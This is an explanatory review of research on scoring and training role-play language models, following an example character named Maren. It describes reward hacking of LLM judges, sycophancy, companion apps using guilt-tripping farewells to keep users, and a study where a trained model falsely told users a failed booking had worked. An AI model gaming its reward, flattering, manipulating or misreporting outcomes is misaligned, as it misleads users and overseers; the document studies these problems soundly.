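Two versions of the Chinese model Doubao trained on role-play did worse at recognition than the general versions they came from. Training in step-by-step reasoning seemed to help. QwQ-32B, which had that training, scored 54.0%, compared with 37.7% for Qwen2.5-32B, a similar model without it. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to how well today's best models would do.

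### Counting mistakes over 100 turns

People often disagree about which of two good replies is better, but they agree more easily that a reply is wrong. MiniMax based Role-Play Bench on this difference. If the user asks Maren whether she'll miss him, she might shrug, insult his boat or change the subject, and each answer could please a different reader. If she says she has adored him since they met, most readers would agree that the reply is wrong.

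The benchmark uses 100 character settings in Chinese and 100 in English. In the main version, the model being tested plays both the character and the user for 100 turns, and the program repeats each setting three times. An LLM judge then looks for mistakes in the character's lines only. It reads the conversation in chunks and repeats its assessment to check for consistency, and people calibrate its judgements. Mistakes fall into three groups:

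- World mistakes include mixing up characters or breaking the physical rules of the scene. Two people who have said goodbye and walked apart, for example, shouldn't go on chatting.
- Story mistakes include repeated plot events, empty filler and a sudden change in a character without a reason.
- Interaction mistakes include speaking for the user, ignoring what the user did, or leaving no opening for a reply.

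Most models got worse after about turn 20, MiniMax reports, with weaker writing, slower plots and longer replies.

Counting mistakes still involves some taste. Readers can disagree about whether a passage is empty filler or atmosphere, and a judge has to decide whether a character's change of heart has a good enough reason. A judge that penalises replies for leaving no opening could also count a good ending as a mistake.

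MiniMax's model, M2-her, came first overall but fifth for story quality. The company says the results correlate closely with how models perform in its apps, but gives no figure. It also uses the benchmark to guide development, which gives M2-her an advantage over models developed without it.

### Rating a story after taking part in it

*NARRA-GYM for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges' scores for interactive stories with ratings from people who had played them. A user describes a real situation, such as feeling stuck in a routine, and the model turns it into a story with characters, choices and several acts. Nine models each produced stories for eight invented users, and three LLM judges scored the results on 11 qualities. Separately, 12 people entered their own experiences and rated the resulting stories without knowing which model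 had produced them. They gave 80 ratings in all, each after about 20 minutes of play.

People and judges agreed on the best two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, but ordered the middle models differently. People rated Qwen3.5, Doubao and Gemini 3.1 Pro higher than the judges did. Each model had only about nine human ratings, so some of this disagreement may be due to chance. The differences were small for relevance and coherence and larger for user experience, especially for whether someone would want to use the system again. Huang and colleagues suspect that a plot twist means more to someone who helped bring it about than to a judge who reads the transcript.

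The judges also used the scale very differently. On average, GPT-5.4-mini gave 1.97 out of 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 3.22 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 3.58. GRPO cancels out a constant difference in strictness, but if a judge gives every reply in a group a 5, the policy learns nothing from that group. Gemini gave all eight of Claude Sonnet's stories a 5 for user experience, while GPT-5.4-mini gave them 2.25 on average.

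Averaging the three judges' scores makes the ranking depend less on any one judge, but it can hide disagreement. For two of the eight stories, the judges' scores for user experience were four points apart, the full width of the scale. One of these stories was about a father whose daughter had died. The writing was strong, but one judge found the session almost unusable because the story seemed to have drifted to the wrong character.

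### Scores for one particular person

Even a perfect measure of average taste would be wrong for some users. If 60 out of 100 users want Maren to hold out and 40 want her to light the lamp, a reward model that gives each reply a single score can match the preferences of at most 60 of them.

Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, tried to measure what individual people like. Five volunteers chatted with role-play characters and rated their satisfaction turn by turn, giving about 1,000 ratings each. For each volunteer, the researchers trained a user simulator on that person's messages and had a language model turn the ratings into a rubric, with rules about what that person likes and dislikes.

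In a test of the simulators, a judge saw pairs of messages, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated message 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. When an ordinary language model was prompted to play the user, the judge made this mistake only 18% of the time. The trained simulators therefore write much more like the volunteers than the prompted model does, though this doesn't prove that their reactions match what the volunteers would enjoy.

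Zhu and colleagues tested the rubrics on conversations they had set aside. They took pairs of replies from the same conversation that the volunteer had rated differently, and checked whether the judge ranked them in the same order as the volunteer.

| Rubric | Judge also read the user's next message | Average agreement with the volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Yes | 61.3% |
| Personal | No | 55.1% |
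| General role-play quality | Yes | 50.7% |
| General role-play quality | No | 48.0% |
| Reconstruction of MiniMax's criteria | No | 46.7% |

For these five people, the general rubric was no better than guessing. The personal rubric did better, but its agreement ranged from 52.6% for one volunteer to 74.3% for another. It also depended a good deal on the user's next message, which doesn't exist yet when best-of-N selection chooses a reply. The 55.1% figure is more relevant there, unless a simulator first writes a likely reaction to each candidate.

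These percentages aren't directly comparable with those on RoleRMBench. This test compares replies from different points in a conversation, which answer different messages, and the researchers didn't discard close calls. It also measures agreement with one person's satisfaction during a real conversation, rather than with a panel's judgement of clear cases. A reward model could agree with the panel and still predict poorly what a given user enjoys.

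Zhu and colleagues tested MiniMax's criteria with their own judge and had no access to the company's full scoring procedure, so their result isn't a direct test of Role-Play Bench. But when they let the five simulated users talk to 16 models, M2-her came 14th overall, though it had come first on MiniMax's own test against different competitors. The simulated users also preferred different models. Qwen3-Max had the best personal score for one of them and came 13th for another. The volunteers haven't compared all 16 models, so these rankings still depend on the simulated users and the rubrics.

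### Replies that nobody wrote to raise the score

Most role-play tests give the model a fixed conversation to continue, and the quality of that conversation affects the result. Zhu and colleagues took five real conversations and rewrote only the character's earlier lines. Better lines raised the scores of the next replies by about 0.21 points out of 5, and worse ones lowered them by about 0.13. In RoleRMBench, the two replies being compared share the same history, so neither gets an advantage from it. In an app, though, Maren continues from her own earlier replies, including any bad ones.

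Training a policy on the scores creates a bigger difference between the test and later use. The pairs in RoleRMBench come from existing datasets and DeepSeek-V3.1, and none of the replies come from a policy trained to raise the score being tested. The conversations in NARRA-Gym are new, but the models that produced them were not trained on its judges' scores either.

Suppose a reward model adds a point to a reply's score whenever Maren mentions her drowned brother. If the extra point changes the winner in only two of 100 test pairs, it lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points, and the model could still reach 88%. But a policy trained on that score can learn to mention the brother in every reply. The extra point then affects every reply's score, and the accuracy measured beforehand is a poor guide to how well the reward model judges those replies.

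On the RoleRMBench project page, Ding and colleagues call most existing reward models unreliable for both evaluating and training role-play agents. The models' low accuracies support the warning about evaluation and make the one about training plausible. But Ding and colleagues didn't train an agent against RoleRM either, so its 88.32% accuracy doesn't show that people would prefer an agent trained that way.

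## When the score rises but the role-play does not improve

Suppose an LLM judge adds 0.2 to any of Maren's replies that mentions her drowned brother. A reply that deserves 0.6 but mentions him for no particular reason gets 0.8 and beats a better reply that doesn't mention him and gets the 0.7 it deserves.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

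$$\text{judge's score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Bias is what the judge adds to or subtracts from a score for features that don't make a reply better or worse. Noise is the random part of the score, which changes if the judge scores the same reply again. Under one definition, reward hacking occurs when the average bias rises during training while the average true quality stays level or falls. If a policy picks up a few phrases that raise the judge's score but its replies also get better, that isn't reward hacking by this definition.

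Role-play has no answer key, so researchers compare the training score with a second measure, such as human ratings or a separate test. If the training score keeps rising while the second measure falls, they usually treat this as a sign of reward hacking, although the second measure may have biases too.

### How a small bias grows

Suppose one in ten of Maren's replies brings up her brother for no reason, and the reward model always scores such a reply highest. With four candidates, the chance that at least one mentions him is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, so best-of-N selection more than triples how often the user hears about him. With 16 candidates, the chance is 81%.

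Suppose a group in GRPO training contains three replies that score 0.7 on merit and the weaker one, which scores 0.8 because of its bonus. GRPO gives the three good replies an advantage of about −0.58 each and the weak one +1.73, so only the worst reply becomes more likely. In later rounds, more groups contain a mention of the brother, and GRPO reinforces it again.

Once every reply mentions the brother, the bonus is the same for the whole group and cancels out. GRPO then stops reinforcing the habit but doesn't remove it. If one reply leaves him out, it scores lower than the rest, and GRPO makes that reply less likely.

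Noise does less damage than bias over a long training run, because the feature it favours changes from group to group, while bias keeps favouring the same one.

### Gestures that fit any character

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization*, ran into this problem when they trained small language models for role-play. Before each reply, the model worked out what was happening and what the other person wanted, then how the character would feel given their background and flaws, and finally what the character would do, even if unwise. The reply mixed speech, actions and private thoughts.

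An LLM judge scored both the reasoning and the reply. It scored the reply on conversational ability, character consistency, responsiveness to the other person and progress in the story. A program also checked the format.

Rewards rose, but the models kept writing actions, thoughts and lines that would suit many characters. The paper illustrates generic writing with a reply from an untrained model playing a geologist who has amber eyes, a scar across her nose and clipped speech. In the reply, she leads the way with "eyes scanning the environment" and tells the others to stay close, as any cautious expedition leader might. A similarly generic reply for Maren would have her sigh and take a long look out to sea.

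A sigh isn't out of character for Maren, so a judge is unlikely to penalise it. If the rest of the reply is good, GRPO reinforces the sigh too, because every word in a reply gets the same advantage.

The researchers tested the trained models on CoSER, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared ordinary GRPO with their own method, Role-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO):

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | RAPO |
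|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Storyline consistency | 48.09 | 53.27 | 55.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Character fidelity | 37.42 | 34.45 | 37.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | Storyline consistency | 47.01 | 55.60 | 55.41 |
| Qwen3-4B | Character fidelity | 35.72 | 34.64 | 39.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Storyline consistency | 37.39 | 52.99 | 53.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Character fidelity | 30.22 | 35.08 | 33.99 |

With GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B's score for storyline consistency rose by about 5 points, but its score for fidelity to the character fell by 3. Fidelity fell by about 1 point for Qwen3-4B and rose by almost 5 for Llama-3.1-8B.

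The loss for Qwen2.5-7B looks like reward hacking, but there are other explanations. The untrained models answered without the three-step reasoning, so the table mixes the effects of training and the added reasoning. On CharacterBench, the reasoning alone lowered the score of an untrained Qwen2.5-14B from 3.77 to 3.68.

The results also differed on CharacterEval, which uses its own reward model and tests in Chinese. GRPO raised four of Qwen2.5-7B's five consistency scores, and their average rose from 2.83 to 3.20. The fifth, for how well the character's behaviour fits, fell from 2.99 to 2.74. Coherence also fell, from 3.87 to 3.33. A model that relies on stock gestures would be expected to score lower on behaviour, but the tests taken together don't show that GRPO made this model worse at staying in character.

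### Giving more weight to words that depend on the profile

RAPO leaves the judge's score alone and changes how strongly that score affects each word. (Language models actually work with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) To find the words that depend on the character, the program runs the model twice on the same reply, once with the profile and once without it. At each word, it compares how uncertain the model is about what comes next:

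$$d = H_{\text{without}} - H_{\text{with}}$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next word that is 0 when the model gives one word a probability of 1. To compute it, the program multiplies each possible word's probability $q$ by $\ln q$, adds the results and reverses the sign.

For example, Maren's reply begins "I lost my", and the model assigns probability only to "brother" and "boat" as the next word. Without the profile, each has a 50% chance, which gives an entropy of 0.69. With the profile, "brother" rises to 77% and the entropy falls by 0.15 to 0.54.

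If the difference is smaller than 0.1 in either direction, the word keeps its normal weight of 1. Otherwise, the weight in Xu and colleagues' main experiments is

$$w = \begin{cases} 1 + \min(|d|,\ 0.2) & \text{if the reply's advantage is zero or positive} \\ 1 - \min(|d|,\ 0.1) & \text{if it is negative} \end{cases}$$

With a difference of 0.15, "brother" gets a weight of 1.15 in a good reply and 0.90 in a bad one. Training therefore reinforces the word a little more when the reply succeeds and discourages it a little less when the reply fails. This is meant to keep one bad attempt from making the policy show less character.

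A stock sigh in a good reply keeps its weight of 1, so RAPO still reinforces it. The method only gives words specific to Maren up to 20% more weight, and it can overlook some of those words. Suppose the user asks Maren to light the lamp. Without the profile, the model gives "yes" a 77% chance and "no" 23%, and the profile reverses these numbers. Her more likely answer has changed from "yes" to "no", but the uncertainty is the same, so the difference is 0. The researchers acknowledge this weakness.

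RAPO gave both Qwen models higher fidelity than GRPO did, but only Qwen3-4B ended clearly above its starting level. Qwen2.5-7B finished at 37.50, almost where it began. For Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO did slightly better on fidelity. On CharacterEval, RAPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's behaviour score to 3.81, compared with 2.74 for GRPO, but RAPO's average of 3.14 over the five consistency measures was slightly lower than GRPO's.

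Five doctoral students also compared role-plays from 20 scenes for each of the three models. They preferred RAPO to the untrained models 70% of the time and to the other training methods 55% to 60% of the time. This is the best evidence that the method helps, though the sample is small. The students used the same four criteria as the reward for the reply, so their ratings can reveal where the LLM judge misapplied the criteria but not whether the criteria are flawed.

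### Comparing replies with each other

*CPO* (Comparative Policy Optimization; Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) aims to improve the scoring itself. An LLM judge that sees one reply at a time may give the same reply 0.8 on one reading and 0.7 or 0.9 on another. When the replies in a group are about equally good, these differences can decide which ones GRPO reinforces. In CPO, the judge therefore reads all 16 replies to a prompt together and scores them relative to each other. A separate penalty discourages overlong replies.

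The researchers tested this idea by having people and three LLM judges score five replies in each of 50 dialogues. Scoring the replies together raised the judges' correlation with the human scores by 25% for DeepSeek-R1, 21% for GPT-4o and 15% for Qwen2.5-72B, the model that supplied the training reward.

The trained policies improved much less:

| Model | CharacterEval: before, GRPO, CPO | CharacterBench: before, GRPO, CPO |
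|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.29, 3.30, 3.36 | 3.33, 3.41, 3.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.38, 3.37, 3.38 | 3.57, 3.55, 3.59 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.20, 3.16, 3.20 | 3.29, 3.31, 3.36 |

CPO did not change the two larger models' scores on CharacterEval. Three graduate students compared conversations by the 7B model and preferred CPO to GRPO more often than the reverse, but by a smaller margin than the LLM judge did. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.473, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

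Comparing replies mainly reduces noise. A judge that reads 16 replies in which Maren sighs and looks out to sea may notice that the gesture is generic, but a judge that likes mentions of her brother will probably still like them side by side. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with CPO, fidelity fell to 28.73, the lowest of the five methods they tried. This suggests that comparing replies is not enough to protect character, although their judge and data differed from those in the original experiment, and their policy had to reason before replying.

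GRPO also reinforces the best replies in a group even when every reply is out of character. *CRPO* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by splitting the reward in two. It compares the task score within the group, as GRPO does, but compares the style score with a running average for that character. Suppose four replies get 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 for style, while Maren's running average is 0.6. Under GRPO, the two replies with 0.3 would have an advantage of +1, but all four are below the running average that CRPO uses.

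They also add to each group a reply written without the profile, as an example of what to avoid. They report better role-play than GRPO with both models they trained, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. But a reply can sound unlike a generic assistant without sounding like Maren, for example if she growled about the navy in every sentence.

### Stories that become alike

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) report a clear case of reward hacking in fiction in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to write short stories, using a reward model trained on human preferences between stories. The reward kept rising, but Qwen's score on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a separate automatic test, peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8 by the end of the 200 training steps.

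By then, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. The reasoning it wrote before each story also became repetitive, although the reward model didn't score that reasoning. The share of reasoning passages that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

A reward model that reads one story at a time can't detect repetition across stories. A space adventure may be a good answer to one prompt, and the repetition only shows when someone reads twenty of them. Similarly, if Maren, a pirate and a Victorian detective in the same app all sigh and look out to sea, a reader would have to compare their replies to notice.

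Loss of variety can also show up as lower entropy, a measure of the policy's uncertainty. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, entropy under GRPO fell steadily towards zero as the policy settled on the same few continuations. Under RAPO, it rose from about 1.3 to 2.0 before levelling off. RAPO reduces the penalty for character-specific words in bad replies. When they removed this reduction, entropy fell again, so it seems to matter for variety. MiniMax, which saw its model repeat a few safe patterns, stops training when variety drops sharply.

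Baldo and colleagues instead update the reward during training, with a method they call Dynalize. Every five steps, a language model checks 32 of the policy's recent stories and their scores for patterns that seem to raise the score, and it can add one new penalty to a list. Another model then checks every new story against the list, and the program subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each listed pattern that model finds. A penalty no longer applies once its pattern disappears.

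With these penalties, the policy peaked at 62.1 on the separate test and ended at 60.5. Towards the end of training, the reward model scored it at 10.93, compared with 12.19 for the policy trained without the penalties. A developer who looked only at the reward model's score would have picked the policy that did worse on the separate test.

The researchers also tried fixing the reward model in advance for their other task, counselling conversations. They took the bad habits that Dynalize had found, built about 15,000 new training pairs that favoured replies without them, and retrained the reward model. The next policy still hacked it, mostly in new ways. The old and new reward models had almost the same average accuracy on test pairs, 78.48% and 78.61%, so test accuracy did not reveal the problem.

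Training on several turns of conversation didn't prevent reward hacking either. The counselling score still rose while quality fell, even though the reward model's input included the earlier replies, which all began with "Okay". The researchers didn't repeat these two experiments with stories.

### Planted biases and incomplete rubrics

In ordinary training, several biases act at once, which makes it hard to tell when the policy starts exploiting one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore added known biases to the reward. They used an LLM judge's score as a stand-in for true quality and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a particular format. This let them track the first judge's score and the bonus separately.

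One study trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and on health questions, with one planted bias per run. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. In the health runs, it began at step 68 with a bias towards blessings and at step 91 with a bias towards particular words, but only at step 460 with a bias towards self-praise.

The policy tended to find a bias sooner if the rewarded feature had appeared more often in good answers early in training. GRPO then reinforces the feature along with those answers before the policy has learned to exploit the bonus. This pattern comes from only six runs, but if it holds for role-play, a policy could quickly find a bonus for mentioning Maren's brother, because he comes up in many of her best scenes.

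None of these runs trained on creative tasks, but the researchers also tested the trained models on WritingBench, a writing benchmark. After instruction-following training, the score fell from 4.5 to 4.4 without a planted bias and to between 3.9 and 4.0 with one. After health training, it was 4.1 without a planted bias, 3.3 with the bonus for self-praise and 4.0 with each of the other biases. A bias learned on other tasks may therefore also make a model's writing worse.

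A stronger judge should make fewer mistakes, but it can only apply the rubric it has. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates judging errors from flaws in the rubric, using medical and science questions. It examines criteria that the training judge had newly begun to count as satisfied. With a weak judge on medical questions, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these at first and 65% later in training. With a strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

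The policy trained with the strong judge still got worse in other ways. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. The trained model's answers had become more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little of it penalised errors or padding.

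A role-play rubric could fail in the same way. If it gives points for emotion, a gesture, a reference to the past and a new development, Maren can include all four in every reply and exhaust the user. Liu and colleagues' story-ending policy failed in the opposite direction, avoiding faults by leaving out parts of the plot. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding a random part of the rubric at each training step, so a policy can't rely on one template that satisfies every criterion.

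*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to continue human conversations and found behaviour similar to that in the medical studies, neither of which involves conversation between characters. Models trained against a small LLM judge learned to write very long replies, confirm things unnecessarily and ask superfluous questions. Some put several alternative lines in brackets for the judge to choose from, as if Maren both agreed and refused to light the lamp. Adding a reward based on length led to other hacks. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge, but the researchers didn't train models against it, so the models had no chance to learn its weaknesses.

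### Predicting which loophole comes first

A judge may have many weaknesses that a policy never discovers. To predict which one the policy will exploit first, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) multiplies two rates measured before training: how often the policy already produces a pattern, and how often the judge wrongly accepts it. With 256 answers per training step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and is wrongly accepted half the time yields about 2.6 undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 0.2% of answers and is wrongly accepted 90% of the time yields about 0.5, so the first pattern is the greater danger even though the judge rejects it more reliably.

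The tests used maths problems, where a program could check the answers. The judges sometimes accepted a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct solution. In the main experiments, a policy exploited a judge in 12 runs, and the pattern with the highest product came first in all 12. Selecting by the judge's error rate alone gave the right pattern in only six.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a false solution is often the only answer in its group that earns a reward, so GRPO gives it a large advantage. The researchers had also planted the patterns in the policy's earlier training data, because the original model almost never produced them.

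They didn't test creative tasks, where the method is harder to apply. A curly bracket is always the wrong answer to a maths problem, but a sigh from Maren is only wrong when she sighs too often or for no reason. A developer would need human readers to mark the replies in which a gesture adds nothing, then check how many of those the judge scores highly. But nobody would have to plant the sighs. If untrained models already use stock gestures often and judges usually let them pass, a policy could begin exploiting them early in training.

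## From rewarded engagement to flattery and manipulation

Stock sighs and needless mentions of a dead brother harm only the story. When the score depends on how the user reacts, a policy can also raise it by influencing the user, for example by praising him until he likes Maren more or by making it hard for him to leave.

Much of what pleases a user is perfectly fine, so some distinctions help. Suppose a user tells Maren, speaking as himself, that he is about to quit his job to write a novel. He shows her the first page, which is weak. She could respond in several ways:

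- Warmth is a matter of tone. "I'm glad you showed me. That took nerve."
- Flattery is praise or agreement given because it pleases and not because it is warranted. "I've never read a better opening."
- Persuasion gives him reasons he can weigh. "You have two months' savings. Keep the job until you have a draft."
- Manipulation exploits a weakness or goes around his judgement, against or without regard to his interests. Maren knows he is lonely and says, "If you go back to that office, I'll have nobody."

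Warmth is compatible with honest criticism. Maren can be glad that he showed her the page and still tell him it needs work. Flattery can also manipulate, for instance if she praises the page so that he won't show it to a friend who might be franker.

None of this requires the policy to have intentions. One can test for flattery by checking whether a model's verdict on a person changes when that person is the user. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) do this in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* by showing a model the same story twice, once as a stranger's and once as the user's own. They compare only the verdicts, so a gentle "you were wrong" counts the same as a blunt one.

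Manipulation is harder to detect because a persuaded user and a manipulated one may make the same decision. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) therefore measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much people's beliefs and behaviour change in its experiments.

### The courtier who flatters a queen

Suppose the user plays a young queen and the policy plays Lord Ambrose, whose profile describes a shameless flatterer. He tells the queen that her wisdom puts the sun to shame. Nobody is deceived, because the queen is fictional and the user chose this story knowing that Ambrose is a flatterer. Ambrose would be out of character if he spoke frankly.

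The praise also applies to the user when it concerns something that exists outside the story. If she writes a speech for the queen and Ambrose calls it the finest ever given, he is praising her writing too. That does no harm while she is enjoying the scene. But if she then asks, as herself, whether to enter the speech in a competition, the same praise is a false answer. The story is also hard to separate from the user's life if the queen shares her name and her quarrel with her sister. When Ambrose says that the sister has always envied her, the user may believe it the next time her own sister calls.

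The narrator can also flatter the user through the events of the story. Suppose the queen orders her cavalry across a marsh and Ambrose, her courtier, calls the plan brilliant. In a good story, the horses may sink. If the narrator makes the marsh dry because the user likes to win, the narrator is flattering her, and Ambrose's praise is no longer flattery because the plan worked.

Researchers who study real conversations also have to separate role-play from sincere statements. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, started with 553 conversations donated by users of Replika and Character.AI. They removed very short conversations and role-play unconnected with the user's real identity, which left 145. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* reports many rounds of revision before its annotating model could make the distinction. One participant in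 that study began with repeated sexual role-play, and the chatbot later told this user that their instructions had given rise to a kind of consciousness.

A reward based on the user's reaction doesn't make this distinction. If the user likes both replies equally, Ambrose gets the same reward for telling her that her sister envies her as for praising the queen's wisdom.

### An argument with four premises

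The argument that rewarding engagement leads to flattery and manipulation goes like this:

1. The reward depends on how users respond.
2. Flattery or pressure raises that response in some users.
3. Optimisation finds the replies that raise the reward, including these.
4. Nothing in the reward offsets the gain.

If all four premises are true of a system, its policy will come to flatter or pressure the users on whom this works, even if no developer intends it. But the evidence for the premises comes from different systems, and no single study establishes all four for a role-playing agent with real users.

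### Does the reward depend on users?

Chai's reward models were designed to predict whether users would keep writing. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead used the heart reaction that users of Meta's AI chatbot can leave on a reply. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlate with users returning. Users whose heart ratio was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

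The reward model estimates the chance that a reply will get a heart. Its average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests across ten earlier versions of the chatbot.

The premise is false for many other narrative rewards. A judge that compares Maren's reply with her profile does not measure how the user felt about it. Paid annotators are an intermediate case because they can also fall for flattery. A user may tell Maren that he is lonely, but a policy normally has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general.

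Users' reactions can also shape a model even if they were never used as a reward in training. Suppose a company trains two versions of Maren on a rubric, tries both on live users and keeps the version that more people return to. This is best-of-N selection with whole models as the candidates. The company could truthfully say that it doesn't train on engagement, even though it selects for it. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates became key measures of success for ChatGPT.

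### What happens when a user says goodbye

The best evidence that pressure works on people comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), which examines what happens when users say they are leaving. Across three collections, between 12% and 23% of conversations contained an explicit goodbye, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one. An app can therefore often tell when a user is about to leave.

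The researchers first audited six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then sent a standard goodbye. Two people coded the 200 replies from each app for emotional manipulation. They found it in 59% of the replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, had none.

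They then tested the tactics in one experiment where 1,161 US adults chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The effect size in the table is the difference from the friendly farewell divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

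| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Further messages from the user | Further seconds | Effect size (messages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | | 0.23 | 16 | |
| A hint that she has one more thing to say | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 1.31 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 0.61 |
| Demanding an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 0.67 |
| Complaining that it is too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 0.53 |
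| Pleading that she exists only for the user | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 0.43 |

All five replies kept people longer than the friendly farewell did. The paper reports increases of up to 14-fold. That figure is so large partly because people who got a friendly farewell wrote almost nothing more. In absolute terms, the most effective reply added about three messages and 80 seconds.

People also rated how they felt right after Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why they stayed after the hint. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time, which suggests that angry users wrote a few quick protests and left. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. The researchers also read 250 of the continued conversations. In about three-quarters of them, the user repeated that they wanted to go, and in 43% the user was being polite.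 Some users reassured Jessie while trying to leave.

In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after 5 minutes of chat as after 15. After 15 minutes, average curiosity was 68 out of 100 with the hint and 52 without it, while average enjoyment was 57 with it and 58 without.

These results are limited because the enjoyment questions covered only whether continuing seemed likely to be fun, not whether people were glad afterwards that they had stayed. Jessie was also a stranger, and guilt may need an established bond. A user who has talked to Maren every evening for a month might feel a lot of guilt.

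Still, the experiment shows what a reward for further messages would favour. Under Chai's two-message rule, the friendly farewell would nearly always fail and the hint would often pass. One participant wrote "Are you threatening me?" after Jessie grabbed their arm, and that reply would count as one of the two messages.

### Evidence that flattery keeps people talking

The evidence for flattery is weaker. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model annotated the messages with 28 codes, agreeing moderately well with human annotators. It labelled 37.5% of the chatbots' messages as ascribing grand significance to the user or their ideas, for example by calling an idea worth billions, and 3.6% as claiming that other people admired the user. Conversations tended to last longer after a message that ascribed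 grand significance.

All 19 people had a delusion or something close to it, and most had sought out a support group or a study about harm, so 37.5% is not an estimate for ordinary users. The link with length is only a correlation, as it is for the romantic messages in these logs. Most of the conversations whose model the researchers could identify were with GPT-4o.

Two earlier results also suggest that flattery can earn reward. Chatbots that Jaques and colleagues had rewarded for users' laughter became unusually supportive, and praise became better at raising simulated users' emotion scores during RLVER's training. But neither study measured whether flattery keeps real users talking. The experiments on farewells show that pressure does, while the claim that flattery does is plausible and partly supported.

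### What optimisation has to work with

Training can reinforce only behaviour that a policy already shows sometimes. Li, Menon and colleagues found that seven models released between 2024 and 2025 already withheld a good deal of criticism. They used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Models that blamed the writer when the post was presented as a stranger's often dropped that verdict when it was presented as the user's own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 27.7% of such cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 46.3%, while the opposite change was rare.

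The researchers then added a note about the user's recent mood to the system prompt. On average, notes about loneliness raised the share of withheld verdicts by 12.9 percentage points, notes about distress by 10.3 and notes about joy by 7.8, so vulnerability isn't the whole explanation. In one example, a juror kept quiet about recognising the defendant as a bully from college and pushed for a conviction. The model described this as highly unethical when it judged the post as a stranger's, but when the juror was the user and had been sad lately, it replied that the user's satisfaction was understandable.

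When posts stated an opinion, the models dodged more often than they agreed. A reply that offers sympathy and then changes the subject avoids false praise, but the user still doesn't hear the criticism. The study shows that a reward for pleasing lonely users would have existing behaviour to reinforce, but not that training on engagement caused that behaviour.

### Training on the approval of simulated users

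Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested directly whether training teaches a model harmful ways to please users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been safety-trained. In each round, the model answered simulated users, other language models rated its answers on the users' behalf, and the model trained on the best- and worst-rated conversations. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), works with single replies labelled good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

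The conversations were only one or two turns long and came from four settings:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and rated the model highly if it supported them. The model learned to encourage them and sometimes added practical advice.
- In booking tasks, the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. It learned to claim that the booking had worked or to talk the user out of the trip.
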